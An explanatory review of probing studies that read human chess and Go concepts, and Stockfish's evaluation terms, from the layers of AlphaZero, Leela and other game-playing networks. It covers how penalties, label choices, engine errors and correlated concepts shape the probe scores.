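The exact formula is worth its penalty only if it removes enough error. One side's material starts at 39 points and shrinks as the game goes on, so it varies a lot. Suppose its variance is 100. A probe that always answers the mean then has an error of 100, while the exact count has a penalty of only 4, so the exact count is much better. The difference between the two sides' material varies much less, because players usually trade pieces of equal value. Suppose its variance is 4. Always answering the mean then gives an error of 4, while the exact formula has a penalty of 8, so the fit produces a cruder formula with a low r².

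But if a few activations in a later layer of the trained network already hold the difference, the probe needs only a few weights and incurs almost no penalty. McGrath and colleagues also conclude from the plot that the later layers encode the difference relatively compactly. The penalty is useful for this concept because an unpenalised probe could have read the difference perfectly from the input, which would have shown nothing about what the network had learned.

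### Why do three terms fall in the later layers?

In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, middlegame material and imbalance peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. After about 100,000 training steps, the later layers also predicted Stockfish's imbalance score less well than before, even as AlphaZero continued to improve.

The material result is easy to misread. In the preprint's text, the researchers describe the term that falls with depth as a difference in piece count, but the label is Stockfish's middlegame material score, which also includes amounts that depend on the position. Their own simple difference in piece count rises with depth. The journal version's captions also call two of the plots "material score", although the preprint's captions identify one of them as imbalance.

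The fall is surprising because of how the network is built. Each layer copies what it received and adds something to it. Information in layer 5 should therefore still be there in layer 15 unless the layers in between cover it up or change its form. Suppose a single activation in layer 5 equals Stockfish's threats score, *T*, and *T* has a variance of 1. Four different changes could make it harder for the probe to read by layer 15:

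| What layer 15 holds | Is *T* still there? | r² of a sparse linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| *T* plus an unrelated quantity of equal variance, in one activation | Only partly | 0.50 |
| The size of *T* in one activation and its sign in another | Yes, but a weighted sum can't multiply them | About 0.64 |
| *T* spread over 10,000 activations | Yes, as a weighted sum | 0.75 |
| A different valuation of threats, with a correlation of 0.7 with *T* | Only as far as the two agree | 0.49 |

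(The second row assumes that *T* follows a bell curve around zero, and the third uses λ = 0.01, as in the earlier example.) In every case r² drops from 1 to between about 0.5 and 0.75, so the drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that, for all three terms, the network may use the information in further computations and then discard it, or may re-encode it in a more complex, nonlinear way. They think the terms are probably intermediate results that help later layers but don't feed directly into the evaluation or the choice of move. The possibility that the information spreads out follows from their discussion of sparsity elsewhere. For imbalance specifically, they suggest that AlphaZero may value it differently from Stockfish, because Sadler and Regan had argued from AlphaZero's games that the two treat imbalances differently.

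The network must compute something like these terms, because probes can predict them from its early layers. The positions and labels were the same for every layer, so they can't explain the differences between layers.

The study's penalized linear probe can't show whether the network discarded a term or encoded it nonlinearly or across many activations. Other probes on the same layers would help. If a linear probe with a weaker penalty recovered the term from layer 15, the network would have spread it across many activations. If only a nonlinear probe succeeded, the network might have re-encoded the term, but the probe might also have computed it from the piece positions. If every probe failed, the information would probably be gone or replaced by a different valuation.

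For material and threats, the other plots are more consistent with the network valuing them differently from Stockfish than with a complete loss of the information. The later layers encode the simple difference in piece count better than the early ones do, so they still contain information about who is ahead. They presumably encode less of what Stockfish adds to the count, such as the value of a knight's particular square. When the two sides have equal pieces, as in much of a typical game, these additions account for all of the variation in the label.

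Similarly, mate threats can be predicted better from the later layers than from the early ones, so the later layers don't lose all information about threats. Since Stockfish's threats term ignores whose turn it is, a network that has to choose a move would benefit from replacing it with something more specific. That AlphaZero does this is an inference from related concepts, though, and nobody has identified the replacement in its later layers.

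The evidence that AlphaZero values imbalance differently from Stockfish is weaker. In the preprint, the researchers call the fall in the imbalance score empirical evidence for Sadler and Regan's view, and *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Chess.com's account of the study, presents it the same way. But the score would also fall if AlphaZero valued imbalance as Stockfish does, used the information early and then overwrote it. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues connect the fall to a separate finding that imbalance gets almost no weight when they predict the value head's output from Stockfish's terms. They conclude that the two results are consistent with imbalance having no direct role in the evaluation, which is a more limited claim than that AlphaZero values it differently.

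McGrath and colleagues suggest that the last layers may select moves or compute features outside the set of concepts. A later result on Leela Chess Zero fits the first suggestion. Sandmann and colleagues read out a move ranking after every layer and found that its correlation with the final ranking stayed near zero through the middle layers, then rose sharply in the last few. If AlphaZero's network works similarly, its late layers might overwrite a general score for threats with information about particular moves. But Leela's network is a transformer, and its layers may divide the computation differently.

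Outside researchers can't run the missing tests on AlphaZero because DeepMind hasn't released the network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated the probing on an open Leela network with nearly the same design and found results very similar to AlphaZero's. Their eight concepts were all yes/no questions about the board, and none was a Stockfish term, so the evidence for the fall in threats and imbalance still comes only from AlphaZero.

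### What the researchers claimed

The preprint's central claim is that AlphaZero develops representations "closely related" to a number of human concepts, assuming that a network represents a concept whenever a weighted sum of its activations can predict it. The researchers don't try to prove this assumption. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues write that AlphaZero's activations can be used to reconstruct many human concepts "at least in part", and that the results are far from a complete understanding of the system.

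*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* doesn't claim that AlphaZero uses the concepts. It notes that methods like its own show correlation rather than causation, and that accurate prediction doesn't determine how a concept relates to the network's outputs. It also doesn't claim that its concepts cover everything the network does. Most of the scores level off or fall after the early layers, so the paper concludes that its concepts describe only the earlier part of the network and that the later part will need new methods.

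They tried one such method, which splits a layer's activations into recurring patterns without using labels. Some looked like threats or good candidate moves, but most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. McGrath told ChessBase in 2021 that there were "loads of factors we don't understand yet". Several of the same researchers later searched the network directly for concepts that human players don't yet have, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

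## Do other networks and other sources of labels give the same picture?

Later studies probed other networks, using labels from Stockfish, the rules of the game, players' comments and collections of exercises. Like the AlphaZero study, they found that simple facts about the board are usually easy to read from a trained network. Their results differ on whether human concepts become easier or harder to read in layers closer to the output, and the choice of labels and probes may explain much of the disagreement.

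### Ranking positions instead of predicting a score

To check their method for finding new concepts in AlphaZero, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried it on ideas that players already have, including Stockfish 8's evaluation terms. Instead of predicting a term's value, they looked for weights *v* that put positions in the right order:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

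Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations of a position with the concept, *z*⁻ for those of a position without it, and the dot for a weighted sum. Among the weights that order every training pair correctly, the method picks those with the smallest total size. Weights of zero satisfy every constraint as written, so the actual fit must have needed another condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sums. The score is the share of held-out pairs in the right order, and random weights would score about 0.5.

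The method needs yes/no labels, so Schut and colleagues took 30,000 positions from ChessBase's archive and, for each term, labeled the 5 percent with the highest values as having the concept. A position just below the cutoff for king safety is therefore labeled as lacking it, even if its score is almost the same as that of a position just above. The team tested the last layer of the network's main body (layer 19), two layers of the value head and one of the policy head.

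Stockfish's terms scored between 0.73 and 0.77 on average, depending on the layer. Labels for the presence of a piece type, such as a rook, scored between 0.95 and 0.99. The average for Stockfish hides a large split, which shows in the phased terms at layer 19:

| Term | White | Black | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishops | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| King safety | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Knights | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
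| Mobility | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Passed pawns | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Queens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Rooks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Space | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Threats | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With the middlegame and endgame versions included, the one-sided labels for these nine terms average 0.84 at layer 19, and the differences average 0.66. The bishop term is typical. Across all four layers, 23 of its 24 one-sided scores are 0.9 or 1.0 and the other is 0.5, while its differences score from 0.4 to 0.8.

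Single entries are less reliable than the overall pattern. A score of 0.0 means that the probe put every pair in the wrong order, so the same weights with the opposite sign would have put every pair in the right order. White's king safety scores 0.0 at layer 19 and 1.0 at the next layer, which gets its input from layer 19. A failed fit is therefore a more likely cause of the 0.0 than missing information.

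The six endgame labels for space and queens (White, Black and the difference for each term) also look wrong, because they all have the same four scores: 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. That would happen if the endgame part of both terms were always zero, because the "top 5 percent" would then be the same arbitrary set of positions each time. An arbitrary set should score about 0.5, so chance alone can apparently move an entry by 0.2. The gap between the scores for one side and for the difference is convincing mainly because it recurs in almost every term.

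### Why is the difference between the sides harder to read?

The sparsity penalty explained a similar gap for material in the earlier AlphaZero study, but it isn't enough to explain the gap here, because this method must order the training pairs correctly however large the penalty on the weights becomes.

One likely reason is that the two sides' scores rise and fall together, since both players have many pieces early in the game and few later. Suppose the number of pieces left accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each side's mobility, and that the scores follow bell curves. A probe that used only the number of pieces would then order about 96 percent of the pairs correctly for either side's mobility. For the difference between the two sides, the shared part cancels, so the same probe would be right half the time. These layers do contain information about the stage of the game, since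 the label for it scored 1.0 in all four. A one-sided score close to 1.0 may therefore depend heavily on that information.

The side from which the labels are calculated could add to the problem. AlphaZero's input presents every position from the side of the player to move. If the labels compare White with Black, as their names suggest, then a 20-point lead for the player to move is labelled +20 when that player is White and −20 when it is Black. The two inputs can be identical except for the plane that gives the player's colour. A weighted sum can't use that plane to reverse the sign of everything else, so it would fail to predict the difference between White and Black even if the network computed the lead perfectly. Labels for "mine minus the opponent's", as in the earlier study, avoid this.

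The two AlphaZero studies also look inconsistent on Stockfish's total score, which is a difference between the sides. McGrath and colleagues predicted it with an r² above 0.75. If the values follow a bell curve, such a probe should order roughly 95 percent of the pairs correctly, but Schut and colleagues' scores for the total range from 0.4 to 0.8 in the four layers. Unless the last layers lose most of this information, the low scores reflect how the researchers made the labels or fitted the weights, and are poor evidence that AlphaZero doesn't compare the two sides.

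### Labels from the rules and from players' comments

Hammersborg and Strümke probed their two small-board networks for four rule-defined concepts. The 4×5 network was trained on 25,000 games against itself, and the 6×6 network on 200,000. The positions came from games between saved copies of the networks, with some random moves added for variety.

On the 4×5 board, a linear probe could detect a material advantage first, then a threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 of the 100 rounds of training, and a mate threat after about 50. That order resembles human learning. Being in check stayed hard to detect throughout, even though the network drew almost all its games, which is the correct result with best play. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that check matters less on such a small board because of the proportion of moves that are legal there. AlphaZero's program also removes illegal moves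 itself, so a network used this way needs even less information about check.

Check did become readable from the 6×6 network with training, mostly in its first and last layers. Material advantage and mate threats were already readable before training, which the researchers attribute to the network's larger size and to connections that copy each layer's input forward.

At the other extreme, labels can come from human players' comments, so nobody has to define the concepts. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 9,524 games of Go in which volunteers had reviewed weaker players' moves. For each position, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms the comment contained. They also wrote rules that detect four patterns directly on the board. A "wall", for example, is a row of four adjacent stones of one colour.

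They probed two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and one trained like AlphaZero. They scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. This score is on the same scale as Schut and colleagues' share of correctly ordered pairs, with random guessing at 0.5.

| Label | Imitation network | Self-taught network |
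|---|---|---|
| Rule-defined patterns (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" in a comment | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Wall" in a comment | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| "Cut" in a comment | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "Up" in a comment | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Walls and cuts appear among both the patterns and the words, and the words are much harder to predict. Reviewers often leave out what both players can see, and they mention things that never happened in the game. The top three terms in the published selection are "pincer", "joseki" (a standard local sequence) and "fuseki" (the opening). All three relate to the early game, so a probe could predict them fairly well from how full the board is. The ordinary word "opponents", included as a control, reached 0.85 and 0.89.

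The patterns were easiest to read from early layers and the words from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that written comments describe more abstract ideas, which the networks build up gradually. But reviewers also choose what to mention, and they are more likely to mention a threat to capture when it matters for the next move. Since the later layers are closest to the choice of move, the words could be easiest to read there as much because they describe what is relevant to that choice as because they are abstract.

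### Do human concepts fade in the later layers?

Lomasov and colleagues found the opposite trend with labels from experts. Their network is a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers, which other researchers had trained on Stockfish's evaluations to play without search. The positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of themed exercises. Their most accurate probe, a version of Schut and colleagues' ordering method, reached 85.7 percent for pawn play in the centre and 77.2 percent for centre control. Accuracy typically fell from the early layers to layer 15, where it was between 50 and 65 percent (chance is 50 percent). The researchers call this a "drift toward alien representations", meaning that the later layers represent positions in less human terms.

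The probing method suggests a simpler explanation. The network receives the position as a string of characters followed by a candidate move, and it has to judge that move. Two of the three probes used only the activations at the move's place in the string. The network may use a knight outpost in layer 5 to rate the move more highly, and later layers would then not need to keep information about the outpost at that place. McGrath and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero likewise uses three of Stockfish's terms and then discards them.

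The early scores may not depend on the concept either. In an exercise about advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn, the right move is usually to advance one of those pawns. If the network chose that move, the probe could recognise the theme from the move alone, most easily in the early layers, before the network has combined the move with much other information. The scores are consistent with this. With the ordering method, the three pawn themes and knight outposts all exceed 83 percent, while centre control and open files, which many kinds of move can serve, stay below 79 percent. A probe trained on the move alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from it.

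The third probe used the activations for the whole string, so it should have detected information that had moved elsewhere in the string. Its scores also fell with depth, but it was a weak probe. On standard positions it scored 12 to 17 percentage points below logistic regression on the move alone, even though it could in principle have matched that probe by ignoring the rest of the string. Its failure to find a concept in layer 15 is therefore little evidence that the concept is no longer there.

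Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on their 240 Chess960 positions, where memorised openings don't help. They report that accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 percent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their table, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. The probes may account for part of the drop, because they were trained only on standard positions. Probes trained on Chess960 alone often did even worse, but one would expect that with only 240 positions to fit weights for 1,024 activations. Still, the network plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so some weakening of its concepts is plausible.

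The results fit "used and discarded" at least as well as they fit drift. Not every concept fades, since mate threats in AlphaZero became easier to read all the way to the last layers.

Schut and colleagues' results on the same exercises seem to point the other way as well, with average scores between 0.90 and 0.92 in AlphaZero's late layers, but their labels meant something different. For each exercise, they ran AlphaZero's search and paired the line it preferred with a rejected line whose estimated value was at least 0.2 lower. The weighted sum had to be higher for the preferred line at every step. Weights that tracked only which side stood better could satisfy most of these constraints for every theme, without any information about outposts or open files. Testing the weights for one theme on the pairs from another would show how specific they are.

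### What decides the score?

The probes can be compared more directly now that their labels are clear:

| Study | Labels | Typical score | Easiest to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | Stockfish 8 terms | 0.73 to 0.77 | Little difference among late layers |
| Schut and colleagues | Preferred lines in themed exercises | 0.90 to 0.92 | Little difference among late layers |
| Tomlin and colleagues | Patterns found by rules | 0.96 and 0.98 | Early layers |
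| Tomlin and colleagues | Words in comments | 0.68 and 0.70 | Late layers |
| Lomasov and colleagues | Themes chosen by experts | 77 to 86 percent | Early layers |

The source of the label seems to matter more than the network. The two Go networks in Tomlin and colleagues' study differ in design, training and strength, but their scores across words have a correlation of 0.97. In either network, the average score is 0.28 lower when the labels come from comments rather than rules. Noisy labels may therefore explain a low score for a human concept, and a rule may score high only because it follows directly from the board.

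The two studies with human labels also disagree about depth, for reasons that have little to do with how the networks process concepts. One used activations for the whole board to predict what a reviewer would write about a position. The other mostly used activations for a single move to predict which exercise a position came from. Testing whether the two networks really process human concepts in a different order would require the same labels and the same kind of probe on both.

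### Describing a layer by the moves it prefers

Stockfish's terms can also be useful without a probe. Sandmann and colleagues let each layer of Leela's network choose moves by skipping what the remaining layers would add and feeding the result to the policy head. They then asked how the layer's preferred moves would change a Stockfish 8 term:

preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move) × (term after the move − term before it)

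Suppose a player has three legal moves that change the king-safety term by −20, +10 and +5. An early layer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its preference is −10 + 3 + 1 = −6. A later layer gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so its preference is −2 + 6 + 1.5 = 5.5, which means it favours moves that make the king safer.

In Leela, the early and middle layers gave more weight to creating threats and exposing the opponent's king than to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. In the late layers, the weight on the two defensive aims rose until all four were about equal. This shift was part of a large overall improvement, as the late layers also added most of the playing strength. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 1082 at layer 10 to 2268 for the full network.

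This preference hurts the network in tactical puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice. Some layers found the solution, but later ones replaced it with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, a much larger effect than random changes had. With the change applied at one fixed strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The gain may not extend to ordinary positions, because puzzles favour bold play by design, but it does connect a preference measured with Stockfish's terms to the moves the network chooses.

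This measure describes behaviour, and a layer can favour moves that happen to protect the king without having any activations that represent king safety. The measure also applies Stockfish's terms right after a move, often in the middle of an exchange, when they are least reliable. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that looking only one move ahead is a limitation, and that the network probably uses features that don't match these terms.

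### Letting a language model write the labels

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, replace the fixed list of terms with one that a language model writes. The model proposes "motifs", short programs that return yes or no for any position. To stay on the list, a motif must be true more often in winning positions than in losing ones, by more than one percentage point. The test uses 100,000 positions of each kind, as classified by Stockfish 18. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. A further rule rejects most motifs that largely overlap with a stronger one.

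Eight language models produced 192 motifs this way. Some are familiar, such as the bishop pair, and others have no common name, such as one that requires a two-point lead in material counted only on the squares from c3 to f6. The motifs explained moves better than those the same models suggested without the procedure. The best model's score rose from 0.031 to 0.296 out of 1 on a test of whether a motif still separates good continuations from bad ones in new positions. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 60 percent of their choices, though the uncertainty range (48.5 to 70.9 percent) includes an even split.

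Each of Press and Golubev's motifs is a program that returns yes or no for a position, so it could serve as a probe's label unchanged. The label would be quick to compute, and anyone could read the program to see exactly what it counts. However, Press and Golubev don't examine a network's activations, and they state that their score doesn't measure whether a motif matches an engine's internal reasoning.

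Such labels would still depend on Stockfish, because a motif is listed only if it correlates with Stockfish's evaluation. Probes of a network that represents only who is winning could therefore score above chance on many of them. Some motifs also combine several ideas. The language model Fable 5 wrote one that can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. If a probe predicted that label well, researchers would still have to find out which of the four it had detected.

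## How do errors in the engine's labels distort the results?

Stockfish's king-safety score is always a correct record of what its code computes, so it can be wrong only as a measure of something else. To test whether a network tracks who is winning, researchers need Stockfish's total score to match the truth about the position, which a deep search can approximate. To test whether the network has the human concept of mobility, they need the mobility label to match chess players' judgement.

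### If the errors were random

Suppose a label is the concept plus an error that has nothing to do with the network's activations, and that the error makes up 20 percent of the label's variance. Even if a layer held the concept perfectly, the probe would have no way to predict the error. Its average squared error could not fall below 0.2 of the label's variance, so

highest possible r² = 1 − 0.2 = 0.80.

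If the probe could predict only half of the concept's variance from a layer, r² would be 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. Random error shrinks every layer's score by the same factor, so the scores still rise and fall at the same layers. Comparisons between concepts are less reliable, because one label may contain more error than another.

For yes/no labels, suppose that 10 percent are flipped at random and that a probe is right about the concept in 95 percent of positions. The probe agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

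0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

If 10 percent of a yes-or-no concept's labels are flipped at random, a perfect probe will appear to be 90 percent accurate. Researchers who know the error rate can correct for this. For example, a probe with a measured accuracy of 0.86 has a true accuracy of (0.86 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.95.

Random error also makes the probe harder to fit. In the textbook case, an unpenalised probe with 16,384 weights and 100,000 training positions loses roughly another 0.04, falling from 0.80 to 0.76. A probe that uses only a few activations loses less.

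Handcrafted labels contain almost no random error, because the same position always gets the same score. The closest thing to it is rounding. In the source code published by Debian, Stockfish 12 truncates the final score to a multiple of 16 units, which changes it by at most 15 units, less than a tenth of a pawn.

### Why the errors are mostly systematic

Since the label is a fixed function of the position, so is its error. The activations also depend on the position, so a probe may be able to predict the error along with the concept, and it gets a better score if it does. Suppose again that the error makes up 20 percent of the label's variance, and that it is uncorrelated with the concept:

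| What the probe can read from the layer | r² on the engine's label |
|---|---|
| The concept only | 0.80 |
| The concept and the engine's error | 1.00 |
| The engine's error only | 0.20 |

The probe scores highest on the layer that lets it reproduce the engine's mistakes. Systematic error, unlike random error, can change how scores vary across layers. If early layers contain the information needed to predict the error and later layers drop it, r² falls from 1.00 to 0.80 even though the concept is just as easy to read from the later layers.

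A probe may predict some of Stockfish's mistakes even though AlphaZero never saw Stockfish's scores and had no reason to copy them, because many of these mistakes follow from simple facts about the board that a network may represent for other reasons. In Stockfish 12, the space score multiplies a count of safe squares by a weight squared. The weight is the side's total number of pieces and pawns minus 3, plus an allowance for blocked pawns. With no blocked pawns, a side with all 16 of its pieces and pawns scores more than three times as much for the same safe squares as a side with 10, since 13² is 169 and 7² is 49. This factor is an error if the label is supposed to measure how much room White has, and a probe can predict part of that error by counting pieces. But the factor may be correct if the label is supposed to measure how much the room is worth, because players also consider space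 more important when there are many pieces to place.

Other errors occur where the engine doesn't compute a term. When material, imbalance and pawn structure already put one side roughly seven pawns ahead, Stockfish 12 skips the rest of the evaluation and leaves mobility, king safety and threats at 0. A linear probe can't easily reproduce these zeros, because a weighted sum can't drop to 0 whenever one side is far ahead, so they lower the probe's score. If the player to move is in check, the program prints "none (in check)" instead of an evaluation, and a script that stores the missing value as 0 adds another error. These details differ between versions, so researchers need to check the code of the version they use.

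### The twelve capturable queens

McGrath and colleagues looked for systematic error in the probe for Stockfish 8's total score. They used layer 10 of the network after a million training steps, where the probe did best. For every test position, they computed the squared difference between the probe's prediction and Stockfish's score. They then looked at the positions where this difference was above the 99.95th percentile, which would be about 15 of the 30,000.

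In 12 of these outliers, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The outliers came from the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint the researchers tried, and they didn't tune the cutoff. The split of 12 to about 3 is lopsided, given that either side can lose a queen. It would make sense if "White" here means the player to move, as it does in the network's input, because a player whose queen is attacked can usually move it away on their turn.

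Stockfish's formula gives little credit for a threat to capture a queen. In version 12, a bishop that attacks an undefended queen earns 79 points for the attack and 69 because the queen is hanging, or 162 and 36 in the endgame. The total is worth at most about one pawn, even though the capture wins a queen. Stockfish's search can find the capture, but AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange and use the network to evaluate the position, so the network's value has to account for the coming capture. If White is temporarily a queen behind and can recapture, Stockfish's formula gives a score of about −8 pawns, although the position is about level.

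The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's score, so it could have learned to reproduce this error. It apparently didn't, perhaps because such positions are too rare to affect the fit much. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up White's ability to take the queen, and they call the result a "difference of opinion" between the two programs.

A less interesting explanation is that an imperfect probe usually makes less extreme predictions than its labels, so its largest errors tend to come where the labels are most extreme. Players who are a queen behind with no way to win it back usually resign, so in human games many positions with White a queen behind will come from the middle of an exchange. The probe could therefore be far off in these positions without detecting the capture.

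The researchers mapped the layer's activations with t-SNE, a method that places points with thousands of coordinates on a flat page and tries to keep close neighbours together. The outliers, the positions where the probe fails, lay close to one another. Other positions with extreme Stockfish scores also formed clusters, many of which contained no outliers. So an extreme score alone doesn't produce a large error, and the outliers have something in common inside the network. However, t-SNE can make groups look more distinct than they are, and the map can't show that the common property is a capturable queen. A more direct test would compare the outliers with positions in which White is also a queen behind but can't win it back.

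McGrath and colleagues are more cautious in the journal version, where they leave out the clustering and present the difference in search as a hypothesis. They also write that the queen can be "recaptured as part of an exchange sequence", whereas in the preprint White can often take it without an exchange. In both cases, Stockfish's formula undervalues White's position.

The outliers hardly affect r². Suppose the label has a standard deviation of three pawns (variance 9). Among 30,000 positions, fifteen errors of eight pawns add 15 × 64 / 30,000 = 0.032 to the average squared error, which lowers r² by less than 0.004. Smaller but more frequent errors of the same kind could lower r² much more. If one position in ten falls between the capture of a knight or bishop and the recapture, and the probe is off by three pawns each time, the average squared error rises by 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and r² drops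 by 0.10.

### When one label combines many things

In Stockfish 12, the threats term adds up ten kinds of bonus. One gives 7 points for every square that both sides attack and the opponent doesn't protect strongly. Ten such squares earn 70 points, about as much as the 69-point middlegame bonus for a hanging piece. A position can therefore get a threats label of 70 even if no piece is in danger.

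A low score for a label like this could mean that the network doesn't compute some of the components, or that it values them differently. A simplified threats term with two uncorrelated components, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each with a variance of 1, shows how hard these are to tell apart. Let the engine's label be 2*x*₁ + *x*₂:

| What the layer holds | r² on the engine's label |
|---|---|
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ separately | 1.00 |
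| Only *x*₁ | 0.80 |
| Only the sum *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ | 0.64 |

The network that uses both components but weights them differently from the engine gets a lower score than the one that uses only the first. If the layer represents the components separately, r² is 1.00 regardless of how the network weights them later, because the probe supplies the engine's weights.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity for threats. In the journal version of their paper, they note that the correlation between Stockfish's threats score and what a probe can read of AlphaZero's version rises and then falls during training. If the two differ in how they value threats, a stronger network can get a lower probe score because its judgement has moved away from Stockfish's.

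### Other versions and yes/no cutoffs

Some differences between versions are too small to affect a probe much. The forum thread *Added an eval hash to SF* reproduces threat values from another build of Stockfish, in which a bishop's attack on a knight earns 57 points in the middlegame instead of 55.

Changes to a threshold matter more. Stockfish 12 computes a space score only when material reaches 12,222, while the 2022 code uses a threshold of 11,551. Positions with material between those values get a space score from the later version and 0 from the earlier one. Version 12 also adjusts its total with a "winnable" term, which isn't among the thirteen kinds of score that the AlphaZero researchers took from version 8.

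The correlation between two Stockfish versions' scores would be a useful benchmark for a probe. If their king-safety scores have a correlation of 0.9, a probe on a layer that held one version's score exactly, and nothing else relevant, would get an r² of 0.81 on the other version's score. A probe with an r² of 0.8 would then predict one version's king-safety score about as well as the other version's score does.

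Turning scores into yes/no labels makes small disagreements larger. Suppose two versions' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.95, and a researcher labels the top 5 percent of positions as having the concept, as Schut and colleagues did with Stockfish's terms. About a quarter of the positions that qualify under one version then fail to qualify under the other. These flipped labels belong mostly to positions near the cutoff, so the correction for random flips doesn't apply.

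*ChessQA* (2025), a test of how well language models understand chess, divides engine scores into five ranges from losing to winning and takes the same number of positions from each. It skips positions where the engine has found a forced mate, so the clearest wins are missing from the "winning" category. Equal sampling keeps a model from scoring well by always giving the most common answer, but it also makes lopsided positions more or less common than in real games. Dropping borderline positions could reduce the disagreement near a cutoff, but the remaining positions are easier to classify, so accuracy will rise even if the network is no better at distinguishing close cases.

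### Reducing the errors

The most obvious remedy for the queen captures is to use only quiet positions, in which neither side is in check or about to win material. Stockfish's programmers designed the formula for such positions. But the result then applies only to quiet positions, and r² can fall even though the labels have improved. Suppose the filter reduces the average squared error from 1.8 to 1.2 and the label's variance from 9 to 4, because it removes most positions with a large material difference. Then r² drops from 0.80 to 0.70.

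Some studies need positions where the correct move is a check or a capture. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela's middle layers solved but its final output got wrong. In their main set of these puzzles, 76.9 percent of the correct moves were checks and 77.9 percent were captures.

Researchers can instead label positions with the result of a search, as *ChessQA* does by taking the deepest evaluation available. This corrects most errors about exchanges, but a search returns one number for the whole position, with no separate score for king safety. Applying the king-safety formula at the end of the search's best line would produce a separate score, but for a position several moves after the one being labeled.

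Averaging labels from several engines helps only as far as the engines make different mistakes. If each engine's error has a variance of 0.2 and any two engines' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average over *k* engines has an error variance of

0.2 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

With four engines and unrelated errors, this is 0.05. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.17, hardly better than one engine.

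Chess engines probably share many errors because their programmers borrow from each other. In the forum thread *evaluate loose pieces*, the engine developer Larry Kaufman writes that he introduced a bonus for attacking loose pieces in Rybka, that Ippolit copied it, and that Komodo also has it. *EVAL COMP* (2011), which compares engines' evaluation features to help judge whether programmers had copied them, describes picking features from many engines as typical. Even if programmers didn't borrow, averaging labels across engines would do little to correct errors about capturable queens, because engines that search through exchanges can all leave them out of their formulas.

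For composite terms, researchers can train a separate probe for each component. If one of the ten threat bonuses were missing from the layer, its probe would score low while the others scored high. If the network only weighted the bonuses differently from the engine, all ten probes would score high, provided the layer still held the components separately. Some components are rare, so their probes would have few examples to learn from. The definitions of the components also involve judgement. Stockfish 12 treats a piece as strongly protected if a pawn defends it, or if at least two pieces defend it and fewer than two attack it, and a strong player may disagree in a particular position.

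Examining the largest errors takes little extra work, since the predictions already exist. But McGrath and colleagues expect the capturable queens to be exceptional and think that many errors are failures of the probe, especially for objective concepts such as a contested open file. A person also has to notice the cause, and it's easy to find a pattern in a dozen positions after the fact. The suspected cause should therefore predict errors in positions nobody has looked at. For queen captures, researchers could check in new positions whether the probe's predictions are too favourable to the player to move whenever that player can win a queen, including in the many positions where the error is too small to stand out.

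## How do correlated concepts mislead a probe?

Even accurate labels can mislead a probe. If the player with more material usually also has the safer king, a probe can predict king safety from activations that encode only material.

### Why chess terms move together

An extra rook raises several of a player's scores at once. It attacks up to 14 squares, which adds mobility, and some of those squares may hold undefended pieces, which adds threats. The opponent also has one fewer rook to attack the player's king.

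Some terms share inputs. For example, mobility and king safety both depend on which squares a piece attacks. A white knight attacks two squares from h1 and eight from f5, including g7, which is next to a castled black king on g8. Moving the knight from h1 to f5 therefore changes both scores, and also changes the threats score if an undefended black piece is on d6.

The stage of the game affects nearly every term. Eliot Slater's *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) tracks the number of legal moves through 78 decisive games. The average rose as players developed their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. It was higher for the eventual winners, and the difference grew as the game went on. Playing well tends to improve many terms together, so a probe could score well on several of them by detecting who is winning.

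Stockfish's total score overlaps with the other terms because it includes them. Suppose material supplies 60 percent of the total's variance and is uncorrelated with the rest. A probe for the total then gets an r² of 0.60 on a layer that encodes only material, and a probe for material gets the same r² on a layer that encodes only the total.

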